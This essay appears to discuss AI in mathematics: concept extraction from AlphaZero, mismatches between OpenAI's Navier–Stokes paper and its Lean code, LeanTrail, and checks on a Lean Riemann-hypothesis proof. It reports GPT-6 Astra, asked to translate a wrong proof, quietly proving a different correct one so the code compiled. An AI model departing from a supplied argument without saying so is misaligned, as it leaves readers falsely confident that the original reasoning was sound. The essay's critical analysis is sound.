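
The best v is (½, 0, 0). At the two depths, it gives the preferred line scores of 1.5 and 2, and the weaker line scores of 0.5 and 1. The first activation is higher on the preferred line at both depths. The other two are each higher on the preferred line at one depth and lower at the other, so v gives them zero weight.

The layer that Schut and colleagues searched most closely has 16,384 activations, while one position might supply a few dozen inequalities. With so many more activations than inequalities, some direction v will nearly always satisfy them, whether or not a concept explains the moves. Many of the directions apply only to the position they came from, and others represent concepts people already have.

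### Teachability and novelty

The search for concepts began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the other. Whatever explains such a disagreement is something AlphaZero learned late in training, so it is unlikely to be basic.

The teachability filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples. Schut and colleagues collect *prototypes*, which are new positions where the same v also satisfies the inequalities for the position's preferred and weaker lines. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that picks the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They train it on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities, then test it on the others.

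Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so the researchers also trained control students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less than those trained on a concept's prototypes. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level on that concept that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of ordinary self-play. Filtering for concepts that could be taught this way removed 97.6% of the candidates.

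Students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions did. This complicates the human study, because the prototypes were good teaching material for chess in general, not only for one concept.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions spanned by the activations. In the main layer, the positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and those from the human games spanned 7,857. The extra directions suggested that AlphaZero's games contained concepts absent from the human games.

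They then took the k most important directions from each set of games and measured how well each set could rebuild v:

novelty = (squared error using k human directions) − (squared error using k AlphaZero directions)

Suppose that k is 1 and v is (1, 1). If the human direction is (1, 0), the closest point to v along it is (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If AlphaZero's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the closest point is (0.84, 1.12), with a squared error of 0.04. The novelty is therefore 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A concept passes only if its novelty is positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

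A concept is "novel" here if it is hard to express using the patterns found in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Such a concept isn't necessarily unknown to people. A grandmaster may understand it but rarely get the chance to play it, or may avoid it because it is risky in a timed game against a human.

### The grandmaster study

All four participants hold or have held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test, and no two players had the same set. The study had three phases:

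1. The player solved a first set of puzzles.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's lines of play.
3. The player solved a second set of puzzles, drawn from the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues did not tell the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. They gave the players a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts and asked them to summarise their thinking at every stage.

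| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper prints +6 for the fourth player, which doesn't match its own counts. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

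In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a different square, where a black pawn can attack it. When the pawn advances, the bishop retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

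A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near White's own king that gains space. The grandmaster called the follow-up "not natural". This player's score on the concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

### How much the players learned

Chance alone explains the grandmasters' improvement somewhat better than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is correct (11 more puzzles over 13 concepts), but the standard error is too small. Eight scores rose and two fell, for a net gain of 11, so the standard error must be at least 0.3, whatever the individual changes were. With a standard error of 0.3, the gain would still be statistically significant, but the evidence would be weaker. A cruder test counts only whether each score rose or fell.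 If the ten scores that changed were equally likely to go up or down, eight or more would go up about 5% of the time.

The bigger problem is the lack of a human control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players. The split was random, but with four puzzles per concept and a different set for each player, differences in difficulty were unlikely to average out.

The players may also have learned something much less specific than a concept. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might notice that the answer is often a quiet move that people tend to reject, and could do better on the second test by looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is a fair point, but the possibility is still worth taking seriously because training the student networks on prototypes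 also helped them with unrelated positions. The history of Go is another reason. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research from 2023 which found that human players improved thanks to the creative moves of superhuman programs, and those players learned from the games without anyone extracting a concept.

The control used for the networks would also work for people. Some players would study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, others would study the prototypes, and both groups would take the same concept test. Only a larger gain in the second group would show that players had learned the concepts themselves. This experiment would need more than four players, and few people play at this level. Schut and colleagues seem right to call their study a proof of concept.

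The study counted a puzzle solution as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's, but AlphaZero can make mistakes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested similar programs on Connect Four and Chomp, small games where perfect play is known, and found that very strong programs can keep missing the exact moves that perfect play requires. Nobody can compare AlphaZero's moves with perfect play in a complicated chess position. The grandmaster study also didn't measure whether the players won more games.

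Even on a generous reading, the players met only part of the first section's standard for interpreting a concept. They could sometimes predict AlphaZero's move in a new position, but nobody could say what the concept was. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the bishop and queen puzzles as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces, which would fit many good chess plans. They admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also built a graph that linked the concept to two labelled ones, gaining space and recapturing pieces, but this too is far from a definition. With natural slope, by contrast, the mathematicians had a formula that anybody could apply, although they had supplied most of it themselves.

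### What the method would need in a theorem prover

Schut and colleagues think their approach could be a framework for other systems, but they did not try it on any. AlphaProof looks like the obvious candidate, because its search resembles AlphaZero's and would produce many preferred and weaker lines.

However, two attempts at a Lean proof can differ in their text but use the same idea. The proof in the first section used `apply hPQ` and then `exact hP`, but the single line `exact hPQ hP` does the same thing. If a search favours short proofs, it will rank the one-line version higher, and the inequalities will then describe a preference about notation. Positions are also harder to match than in chess. After three moves, two chess lines have each reached a position in the same game, but after three tactics one Lean proof may have one goal left and another may have four, so somebody would have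 to decide which goals to compare. An attempt that the prover abandoned may also have been one step from success, so some attempts labelled "weaker" may only be unfinished.

Skill should be easier to measure in mathematics than in chess, at least for the student network. Lean can check whether the student has proved a new theorem, so the test need not rely on agreement with the teacher's moves, which can reward bad habits. AlphaProof once opened a proof with a pointless induction on the number 12. A concept for "start with a needless induction" might well pass both of Schut and colleagues' filters, since a student could learn to copy it and it would hardly ever appear in human proofs. But it would fail a test that counted theorems proved within a fixed number of steps.

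Testing mathematicians would be harder than testing grandmasters. Each grandmaster attempted two sets of at least a dozen puzzles, but a single research-level lemma can take days, and a list of Lean goals is much harder to read than a chessboard. It might work to show mathematicians a half-finished proof and ask which lemma to prove next. Mathlib could supply the human proofs needed for the novelty filter. But Mathlib's proofs are edited for publication, unlike an AI prover's, so the filter might pick up untidiness as well as new ideas.

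The assumption I expect to fail most often is that a concept lies along a single direction. It already fails for the networks that learned modular addition, which place each number on a circle and so need two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the cosine is the same for 1 and 6, and for 2 and 5. A method that looks for one direction at a time would find only part of the representation and miss the circle.

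Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed concepts that no single direction captures. For much the same reason, *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), a study of language models, represents a concept by a subspace (several directions at once).

Failing to find a direction for a concept would also be weak evidence that the network lacks it. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed to have no effect on a language model's answers until the researchers slightly changed how they extracted the directions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in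 deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but the deeper layers may still contain the human concepts in a form that the test could not detect.

The method also searches only for plans, meaning reasons to prefer one sequence of moves to another. Applied to a prover, it could find a proof technique, such as proving a more general statement first so that induction works, but it would be much less likely to find a new definition.

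No one seems to have published an attempt to use this method on a theorem prover. The nearest work is *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving*, which improved a language model's proof search by putting human patterns of reasoning into the model. It did not try to extract new concepts from the model.

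## The Navier–Stokes proof whose Lean code differs from its paper

AlphaZero's advice to the grandmasters came without proof. A Lean proof can settle whether a theorem is true, but people mostly learn mathematics from papers written in prose, and a paper's argument may differ from the one in its Lean code. The arguments differ in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which the company released in September 2026 as a 166-page paper with a Lean formalisation.

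### The problem and OpenAI's theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations, used in aircraft design and weather forecasting, describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change over time. Nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can reach a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, works against this by smoothing out differences in velocity. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down.

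OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. The theorem is that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth outside force that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed by time 1, while the fluid's kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit. The theorem doesn't cover a fluid with no outside force.

Finding some force is easy. As OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains, anyone can pick a flow, add up the other terms in the equations and call whatever is left over the force. The hard part is to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the left-over force stays smooth. The paper uses a vortex that gets thinner and faster. If τ is the time remaining and h is a fixed number below 1/100, then near the centre:

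- the radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and the height like τ^(1/2 − h)
- the highest speeds grow like τ^(−1/2 − h)
- the kinetic energy, which is proportional to speed squared times volume, behaves like τ^(−1 − 2h) × τ^(3/2 − h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h)

Whenever the remaining time falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the speeds therefore grow about tenfold and the energy of this central region falls to roughly a tenth. The rest of the construction cancels the parts of the force that would otherwise become infinite.

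About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argued that people no longer had to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. Both claims are reasonable as far as the truth of the theorem is concerned, provided that the Lean statement expresses the theorem correctly. But mathematicians who want the ideas have to turn to the paper, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they find it very hard to learn from.

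### Two small proofs that changed in translation

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people call autoformalisation. The first is to find any Lean proof of a faithful formal statement, using the natural-language proof as a guide. The second is to translate the natural-language proof itself into Lean, preserving every definition, lemma and argument. Only the second task tests whether the natural-language proof is correct.

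They illustrate the difference with two exercises they gave GPT-6 Astra. The first is to show that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They supplied a wrong proof, in which p(x) is factorised as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and is non-negative because both factors are. Both steps fail at x = 0, where p is 1 but the product is −1, and the factor x − 1 is negative. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the proof compiled. Someone who knew only that it compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

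In the second exercise, the supplied proof is correct. The task is to show that the diagonal entries of A² have a non-negative sum, where A is a real symmetric matrix, meaning that swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged. The supplied proof changes coordinates so that only A's eigenvalues remain, on the diagonal, and the sum is then the sum of their squares. The model's Lean proof keeps the original coordinates and shows that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all of A's entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the first method gives 9 + 1 = 10, and the second gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

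Both changes are to be expected from how such systems work. The system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the formal statement, and the kernel doesn't compare the code with the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

### Four derivatives or five

The first mismatch in OpenAI's proof is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns smooth functions F(y₁, y₂) that repeat in both directions, like a wallpaper pattern, and an operator N that measures how fast F changes along one fixed direction:

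N = (√2 − 1) ∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂

The proof has to invert N. If F has average zero, N⁻¹F is the function with average zero whose rate of change along that direction is F. In the paper, the lemma bounds N⁻¹F and its derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs them up to order m + 5.

Fourier analysis shows where these numbers come from. It splits F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Apart from a constant factor, N multiplies wave k by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, so undoing N means dividing by this number, which can be very small:

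| Wave k | (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂ | Factor when undoing N |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.414 | 2.4 |
| (5, −2) | 0.071 | 14 |
| (12, −5) | −0.029 | −34 |
| (29, −12) | 0.012 | 82 |

The factor grows at most in proportion to 1 + |k|, where |k| is the length of the pair k. The rest is a matter of counting powers of |k|:

1. Taking m derivatives multiplies wave k by up to |k|^m, ignoring constants.
2. Undoing N multiplies it by up to |k| again.
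3. If F has bounded derivatives up to order s, its wave k has size at most a constant divided by |k|^s.

Together these limit each wave's contribution to at most about |k|^(m + 1 − s), which is |k|⁻³ when s = m + 4. The number of waves with |k| near R is proportional to R, so their total is at most about R × R⁻³ = R⁻². Adding these totals over R = 1, 2, 3, … gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. With s = m + 3, the sum would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so this argument needs at least four extra derivatives.

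The Lean proof is slightly wasteful because it relies on an auxiliary lemma that requires four more derivatives than the number of powers of |k| to be controlled. Steps 1 and 2 involve m + 1 powers, so the proof requires (m + 1) + 4 = m + 5 derivatives.

The Lean bound is weaker than the paper's. For example, when m = 0, the fourth derivatives of the functions sin(2πny₁)/n⁴ stay the same size as n grows, but their fifth derivatives grow in proportion to n. The paper's bound on N⁻¹F therefore stays fixed, while the Lean bound keeps increasing.

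Both versions are correct. The short argument for four derivatives works, and anyone can check it by hand. F has derivatives of every order, so a bound that uses five may be enough for the rest of the proof, and the Lean proof does reach the final theorem. But the kernel has not checked the paper's four-derivative inequality. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in other Lean theorems in OpenAI's code.

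### A different bound on the pressure

The second mismatch occurs inside the proof of Lemma 10.5, which shows that two solutions of the constructed problem must have the same velocity. The proof studies the difference w between the two velocities and the difference between the two pressures. One step limits an integral that combines these differences over the outer part of a region of size R. Let B measure the size of w in the region and A the size of its gradient. Leaving out constants, the bounds are:

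- paper: (1/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]
- Lean: (B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)

The final terms are the same, but the Lean bound also depends on A. The paper has an inequality that limits B in terms of A, but it doesn't help remove A from the Lean bound, so the two bounds are hard to compare. If the velocities are equal, A and B are both 0. The paper's bound is then exactly 0, while the Lean bound is 1/R², which only approaches 0 as the region grows.

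The difference comes from how the two proofs estimate the pressure. Calculating pressure from velocity involves operations called Riesz transforms. The paper cites a published theorem bounding how much these transforms can enlarge a function when size is measured with the power 3/2. The Lean proof measures size with squares instead, for which the corresponding bound is easy to prove. Using squares requires an extra derivative of w, which introduces A. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time, while the paper's holds only at almost every time.

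Convenience may explain both mismatches. A system writing Lean code to prove the final theorem doesn't need a sharper intermediate bound or the paper's method if an easier bound or method is enough.

AI also helped to find the mismatches. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage and got an answer in just over three minutes. They told the model that they were already concerned about the translation, which could encourage false alarms. Their manual comparison of the paper with the code therefore matters more than the model's agreement.

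### Whether there are two proofs

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues state that their claim is only about the translation into Lean, not about whether the paper's proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem.

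Two examples from a 166-page paper can't show whether the proofs follow the same overall plan. They may share nearly everything except some estimates, or they may differ much more. Bastounis and colleagues expect further mismatches. They also suspect similar ones in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but they did not examine that proof in detail.

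OpenAI's code repository describes its contents as formalisations of the *results* in the two papers. A different proof of the main theorem would fit that description, but the inequality in Lemma 8.6 is also one of the paper's results. The repository explains how to check the code with comparator, but comparator can't detect these mismatches if the trusted statement is only the main theorem.

The theorem is therefore much better supported than the paper. A mathematician who has checked the formal statement can cite the theorem, relying on the Lean proof. Anyone who wants to reuse a lemma or technique from the paper still has to check the printed argument, as with any other paper.

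### Why no program can resolve every ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on faithful translation. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For some polynomial p on the list, the textbook defines n* as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

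If p is x₁² − n, the equation has a solution for n = 0 and n = 1 but not for n = 2. So n* is 2, r is 1/3, and both sides of the identity are 16/9. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has a solution, such as x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so n* doesn't exist and the remark is about an undefined number.

A faithful translator should refuse to translate the second case, but Lean will accept a translation that uses `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. In the second case it gives n* = 0 and r = 1, and the proof compiles. This behaviour resembles Lean's rules for subtraction and division by zero, which caused trouble in translations of contest problems.

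To avoid it every time, a translator would have to decide whether n* exists for each polynomial on the list. This is harder than the *halting problem* of deciding whether a given computer program ever stops, which no program can solve in every case. For a fixed n, deciding whether the polynomial equation has a solution is just as hard as the halting problem, because a search will find a solution if there is one but will run forever if there isn't.

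Now suppose a machine could answer all such questions. It could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop if it reached n*. But if n* doesn't exist, the test never ends, so this method never answers "no". Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method works either, if the list contains every polynomial with at least nine unknowns besides n. Their proof converts a question known to be harder, whether a program runs forever on at least one input, into a question about n*. More complicated definitions give still harder problems, without any upper limit. They summarise this as faithful autoformalisation being harder than any computational problem, by which they mean any problem on a standard scale of difficulty with finite levels.

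### What this means for a single paper

The theorem rules out a program that answers correctly for every possible text, but it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate. For a given polynomial, a person or program may be able to prove whether n* exists, as in the two examples above. Similarly, no program can decide every statement of arithmetic, yet AI systems prove many theorems.

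A research paper also differs from the imagined textbook because its authors are supposed to prove that the objects they define exist. The Fourier argument proves this for N⁻¹F. A translator can require such a proof before accepting a definition. For example, Lean's function `Nat.find` returns the smallest number with a given property only when it receives a proof that such a number exists. If the translator can't find a proof, it can output "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would often have to give this answer.

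Their theorem also doesn't explain the two mismatches in OpenAI's proof. Neither involves an undefined object, and people could identify both by comparing formulas. As in the small exercises, the mismatches almost certainly arose because the test of success was whether the proof compiled.

Practical failures are better evidence that translation is hard. Bastounis and colleagues describe a 2026 project in which Meta reported translating 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined one book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the statements, and judged that none of those formalisations was accurate. Another member, Brian Nugent, looked at the algebraic geometry results and found that the system had proved what Mathlib already contained and failed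 on everything else.

### Auditing a paper with LeanTrail

Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, present LeanTrail, a tool that starts from the paper and looks for each of its definitions, lemmas and theorems in the Lean code. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts the numbered statements from the paper. It also lists the Lean declarations and which ones depend on which.
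2. For each statement in the paper, a text search selects 20 possible Lean counterparts.
3. A language model compares the statements and labels each candidate equivalent, partial or none. The model does not see the proofs.
4. An ordinary program follows the dependencies to find out whether the proof rests on anything unfinished, marked `sorry` in Lean.

Fixed rules then combine the answers. Because the language model isn't used in step 4, its mistakes can't make an unfinished proof count as finished. Some projects also have a *blueprint*, a detailed plan written for people, and LeanTrail searches that too. The table shows the five possible outcomes and how often two annotators judged each correct in a test on 98 statements from three projects.

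| Outcome | Meaning | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Formalized | Equivalent Lean statement with a complete proof | 7 |
| Statement only | Equivalent Lean statement without a complete proof | 5 |
| Partial | Same intended result, but with a real difference | 23 |
| Blueprint only | In the plan but not yet in Lean | 13 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 50 |

One statement in the "partial" group concerns sets of numbers without evenly spaced triples. The paper requires a single constant that works for every set, while the Lean version allows the constant to depend on the set. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", which is easy to overlook.

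LeanTrail gave the right outcome for 91.8% of the statements with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a tool that always answered "missing" would score 51%. Nearly all the errors were on the 48 statements for which "missing" was the wrong answer, where accuracy was roughly 85%.

The two models also made different mistakes. Of the statements that Gemini reported as formalized, 17.9% were not. GPT-6 Sol made no such errors, but it recognised only 52.4% of the formalized statements, compared with Gemini's 85.7%, because it treated harmless differences as substantive. For checking a paper, GPT-6 Sol's mistakes are safer, since they waste a reviewer's time but don't create false confidence. The test included only seven fully formalized statements, so the rates could easily be different on other projects. Venturim and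 colleagues recommend that a person confirm every "formalized" result before anyone relies on it.

The LeanTrail paper does not include a test on OpenAI's proof, but the tool's design suggests that it would label Lemma 8.6 partial, because the Lean version requires more derivatives. It could easily miss the pressure bound, which is a formula inside a proof. It would report both small exercises as formalized, even the one with the wrong factorisation, because it compares only statements, not arguments.

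Auditing the statements can still reduce what a reader has to check. If every lemma in a paper has an equivalent that is proved in Lean, all the lemmas are true, and the reader has to check only the reasoning between them. LeanTrail's record of dependencies could also help find differences between the two arguments. For example, they must differ if the paper derives Theorem 2 from Lemma 1 but the Lean proof of Theorem 2 never uses Lemma 1.

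### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

Bastounis and colleagues could make their comparison within a month because OpenAI had published both the paper and the code. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another Millennium Prize Problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' understanding of the universe, exists in a strict mathematical sense. However, according to Hindustan Times, the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, though it released the model's output for two other results that day.

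The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Waiting could spare other experts months of work on a proof that turns out to be wrong. But it also leaves everyone else unable to judge the claim, and mathematicians told Hindustan Times that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely. The Navier–Stokes case supports their view, since outsiders found the mismatches. OpenAI could also have released the proof as an unverified draft and let experts decide whether to spend time on it. In September the company had set up an independent mathematics advisory group to help review and share new results, but NPR reports that this group has no say in the pace of OpenAI's work.

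A Lean proof would let outsiders check the claim without relying on the committee, but they would first need a faithful formal statement of the problem. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of such statements, lists its version of the Yang–Mills problem as incomplete and not a valid target for a proof.

### Later work on Navier–Stokes

Understanding AI reported that on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. If it holds up, it would give another reason to believe that smooth flows can break down, but it would not show whether the arguments in OpenAI's paper are correct.

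## Checking the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof as both a paper and Lean code, so outsiders could compare the two. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code with only a four-page note. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the code's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

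Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Lean proof passed its main checks within a day. The maintainers of Lean and its library certified it on 21 November in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

### What the hypothesis claims

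The Riemann zeta function, written ζ(s), takes a complex number s = a + bi, whose real part is a. If the real part is greater than 1, the function is an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For example, ζ(2) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.645. The sum doesn't converge when the real part of s is 1 or less, but there is exactly one way to extend the function to every complex number except 1 and keep it differentiable. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

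The zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a formula of Gauss's predicts about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The error is 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is at most √x · ln x / (8π) for all x ≥ 2,657, which is about 550 at a million. A single zero with real part 3/4 would make the error grow almost as fast as x^(3/4) at times, much faster than √x.

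### How Alpöge directed Claude

Anthropic's AI model Claude had attempted the hypothesis before, with almost no mathematical direction. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. His messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. It didn't prove the hypothesis, and Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

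Alpöge had helped examine that result. HeadTopics, citing his note, reports that his own work with Claude began in earnest on 6 October. He first applied existing methods to the problem, and by 20 October he was trying several approaches, including one based on the distribution of primes. He made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining techniques, and the proof of a more general hypothesis followed the next day.

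In this account, Alpöge chose the direction of the research and Claude proposed and developed arguments within it. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one automorphic form (a highly symmetric function) into another with a different group of symmetries. The modular forms that Zubrilina studied are among the simplest automorphic forms. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting a chain of length √X, where X is a quantity in the argument. That detail alone doesn't show how much the suggestion mattered.

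Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He says he has limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, whose symmetries involve larger matrices, and that he released a complete argument before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. An expert can therefore choose a productive direction without being able to judge every step that follows. Lean presumably made this easier, since it could check the steps even when the argument was unfamiliar.

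The August and November attempts don't show how much expert direction contributed, because the November work also lasted weeks instead of days and may have used a different version of Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not name the version and that Alpöge expected some of his descriptions to need correction. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* says that its source documents contain no procedure that a member of the public could repeat with a subscription.

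Some press reports also said the work had produced more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that number, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the line count is a better guide to the proof's size.

### Reading Mathlib's statement

The statement that Alpöge proved was in Mathlib before he started. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on the project that added the theory of the zeta function to the library, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. With one assumption per line, it is:

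```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ,
    riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 →
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

- `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop` gives the claim a name without asserting that it is true. A proof is a separate theorem with this claim as its statement.
- `∀ s : ℂ` means "for every complex number s". Each line that ends in an arrow is an assumption about s.
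- `riemannZeta s = 0` means that s is a zero of the function.
- `¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` means that s is not a trivial zero. The natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the excluded values are −2, −4, −6 and so on.
- `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the zeta function has no value. Mathlib's version still returns a number there, about −0.98. Since that isn't 0, the statement would mean the same without this line.
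- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is one half.

Natural-number arithmetic, which spoiled some of the contest translations, is not a problem here. In ℕ, `1 / 2` would round down to 0, but `s.re` is a real number, so `1 / 2` is the ordinary fraction.

A reader still has to check that `riemannZeta` is the right function. Mathlib builds it from an integral and proves that it equals the infinite sum whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so a reader who understands these two theorems doesn't need to study the integral. A definition that copied the infinite sum would be wrong, because Mathlib assigns the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge. The function would then be 0 at s = 3/4, for example, and the formal hypothesis would be false.

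Other theorems provide more evidence that the definitions are correct. Loeffler and Stoll used their definitions of related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies that infinitely many primes end in 7. Wrong definitions would be unlikely to lead to this result. HeadTopics reports that Andrew Sutherland, who had calculated the murmurations of more than a billion elliptic curves, also tested whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Translated contest problems can be tested by their consequences in the same way.

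### What each check rules out

Sutherland kept a public record of his checks. The joint statement uses four criteria from a post published on Buzzard's blog eight days before Alpöge's release: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves the formal statement, and the proof is valid.

Compiling is the easiest check to repeat. As the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains, a Lean project records the exact versions of Lean and its libraries that it needs, so other people can build it for themselves. All 175,187 files compiled for Sutherland, and dozens of other people reported the same. This excludes missing files and proof steps that don't work, but it doesn't exclude assumptions. These two lines also compile, without a warning:

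```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem main : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

The first line assumes the hypothesis, and the second cites the assumption. Lean's command for listing axioms exposes the trick, because it reports that `main` depends on `shortcut`. For Alpöge's five main theorems, the list contained only the three standard axioms of Lean:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
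- `Quot.sound` lets a definition treat related objects as the same, as when arithmetic modulo 7 treats 3 and 10 as the same number.
- `Classical.choice` selects a member from anything known to be non-empty.

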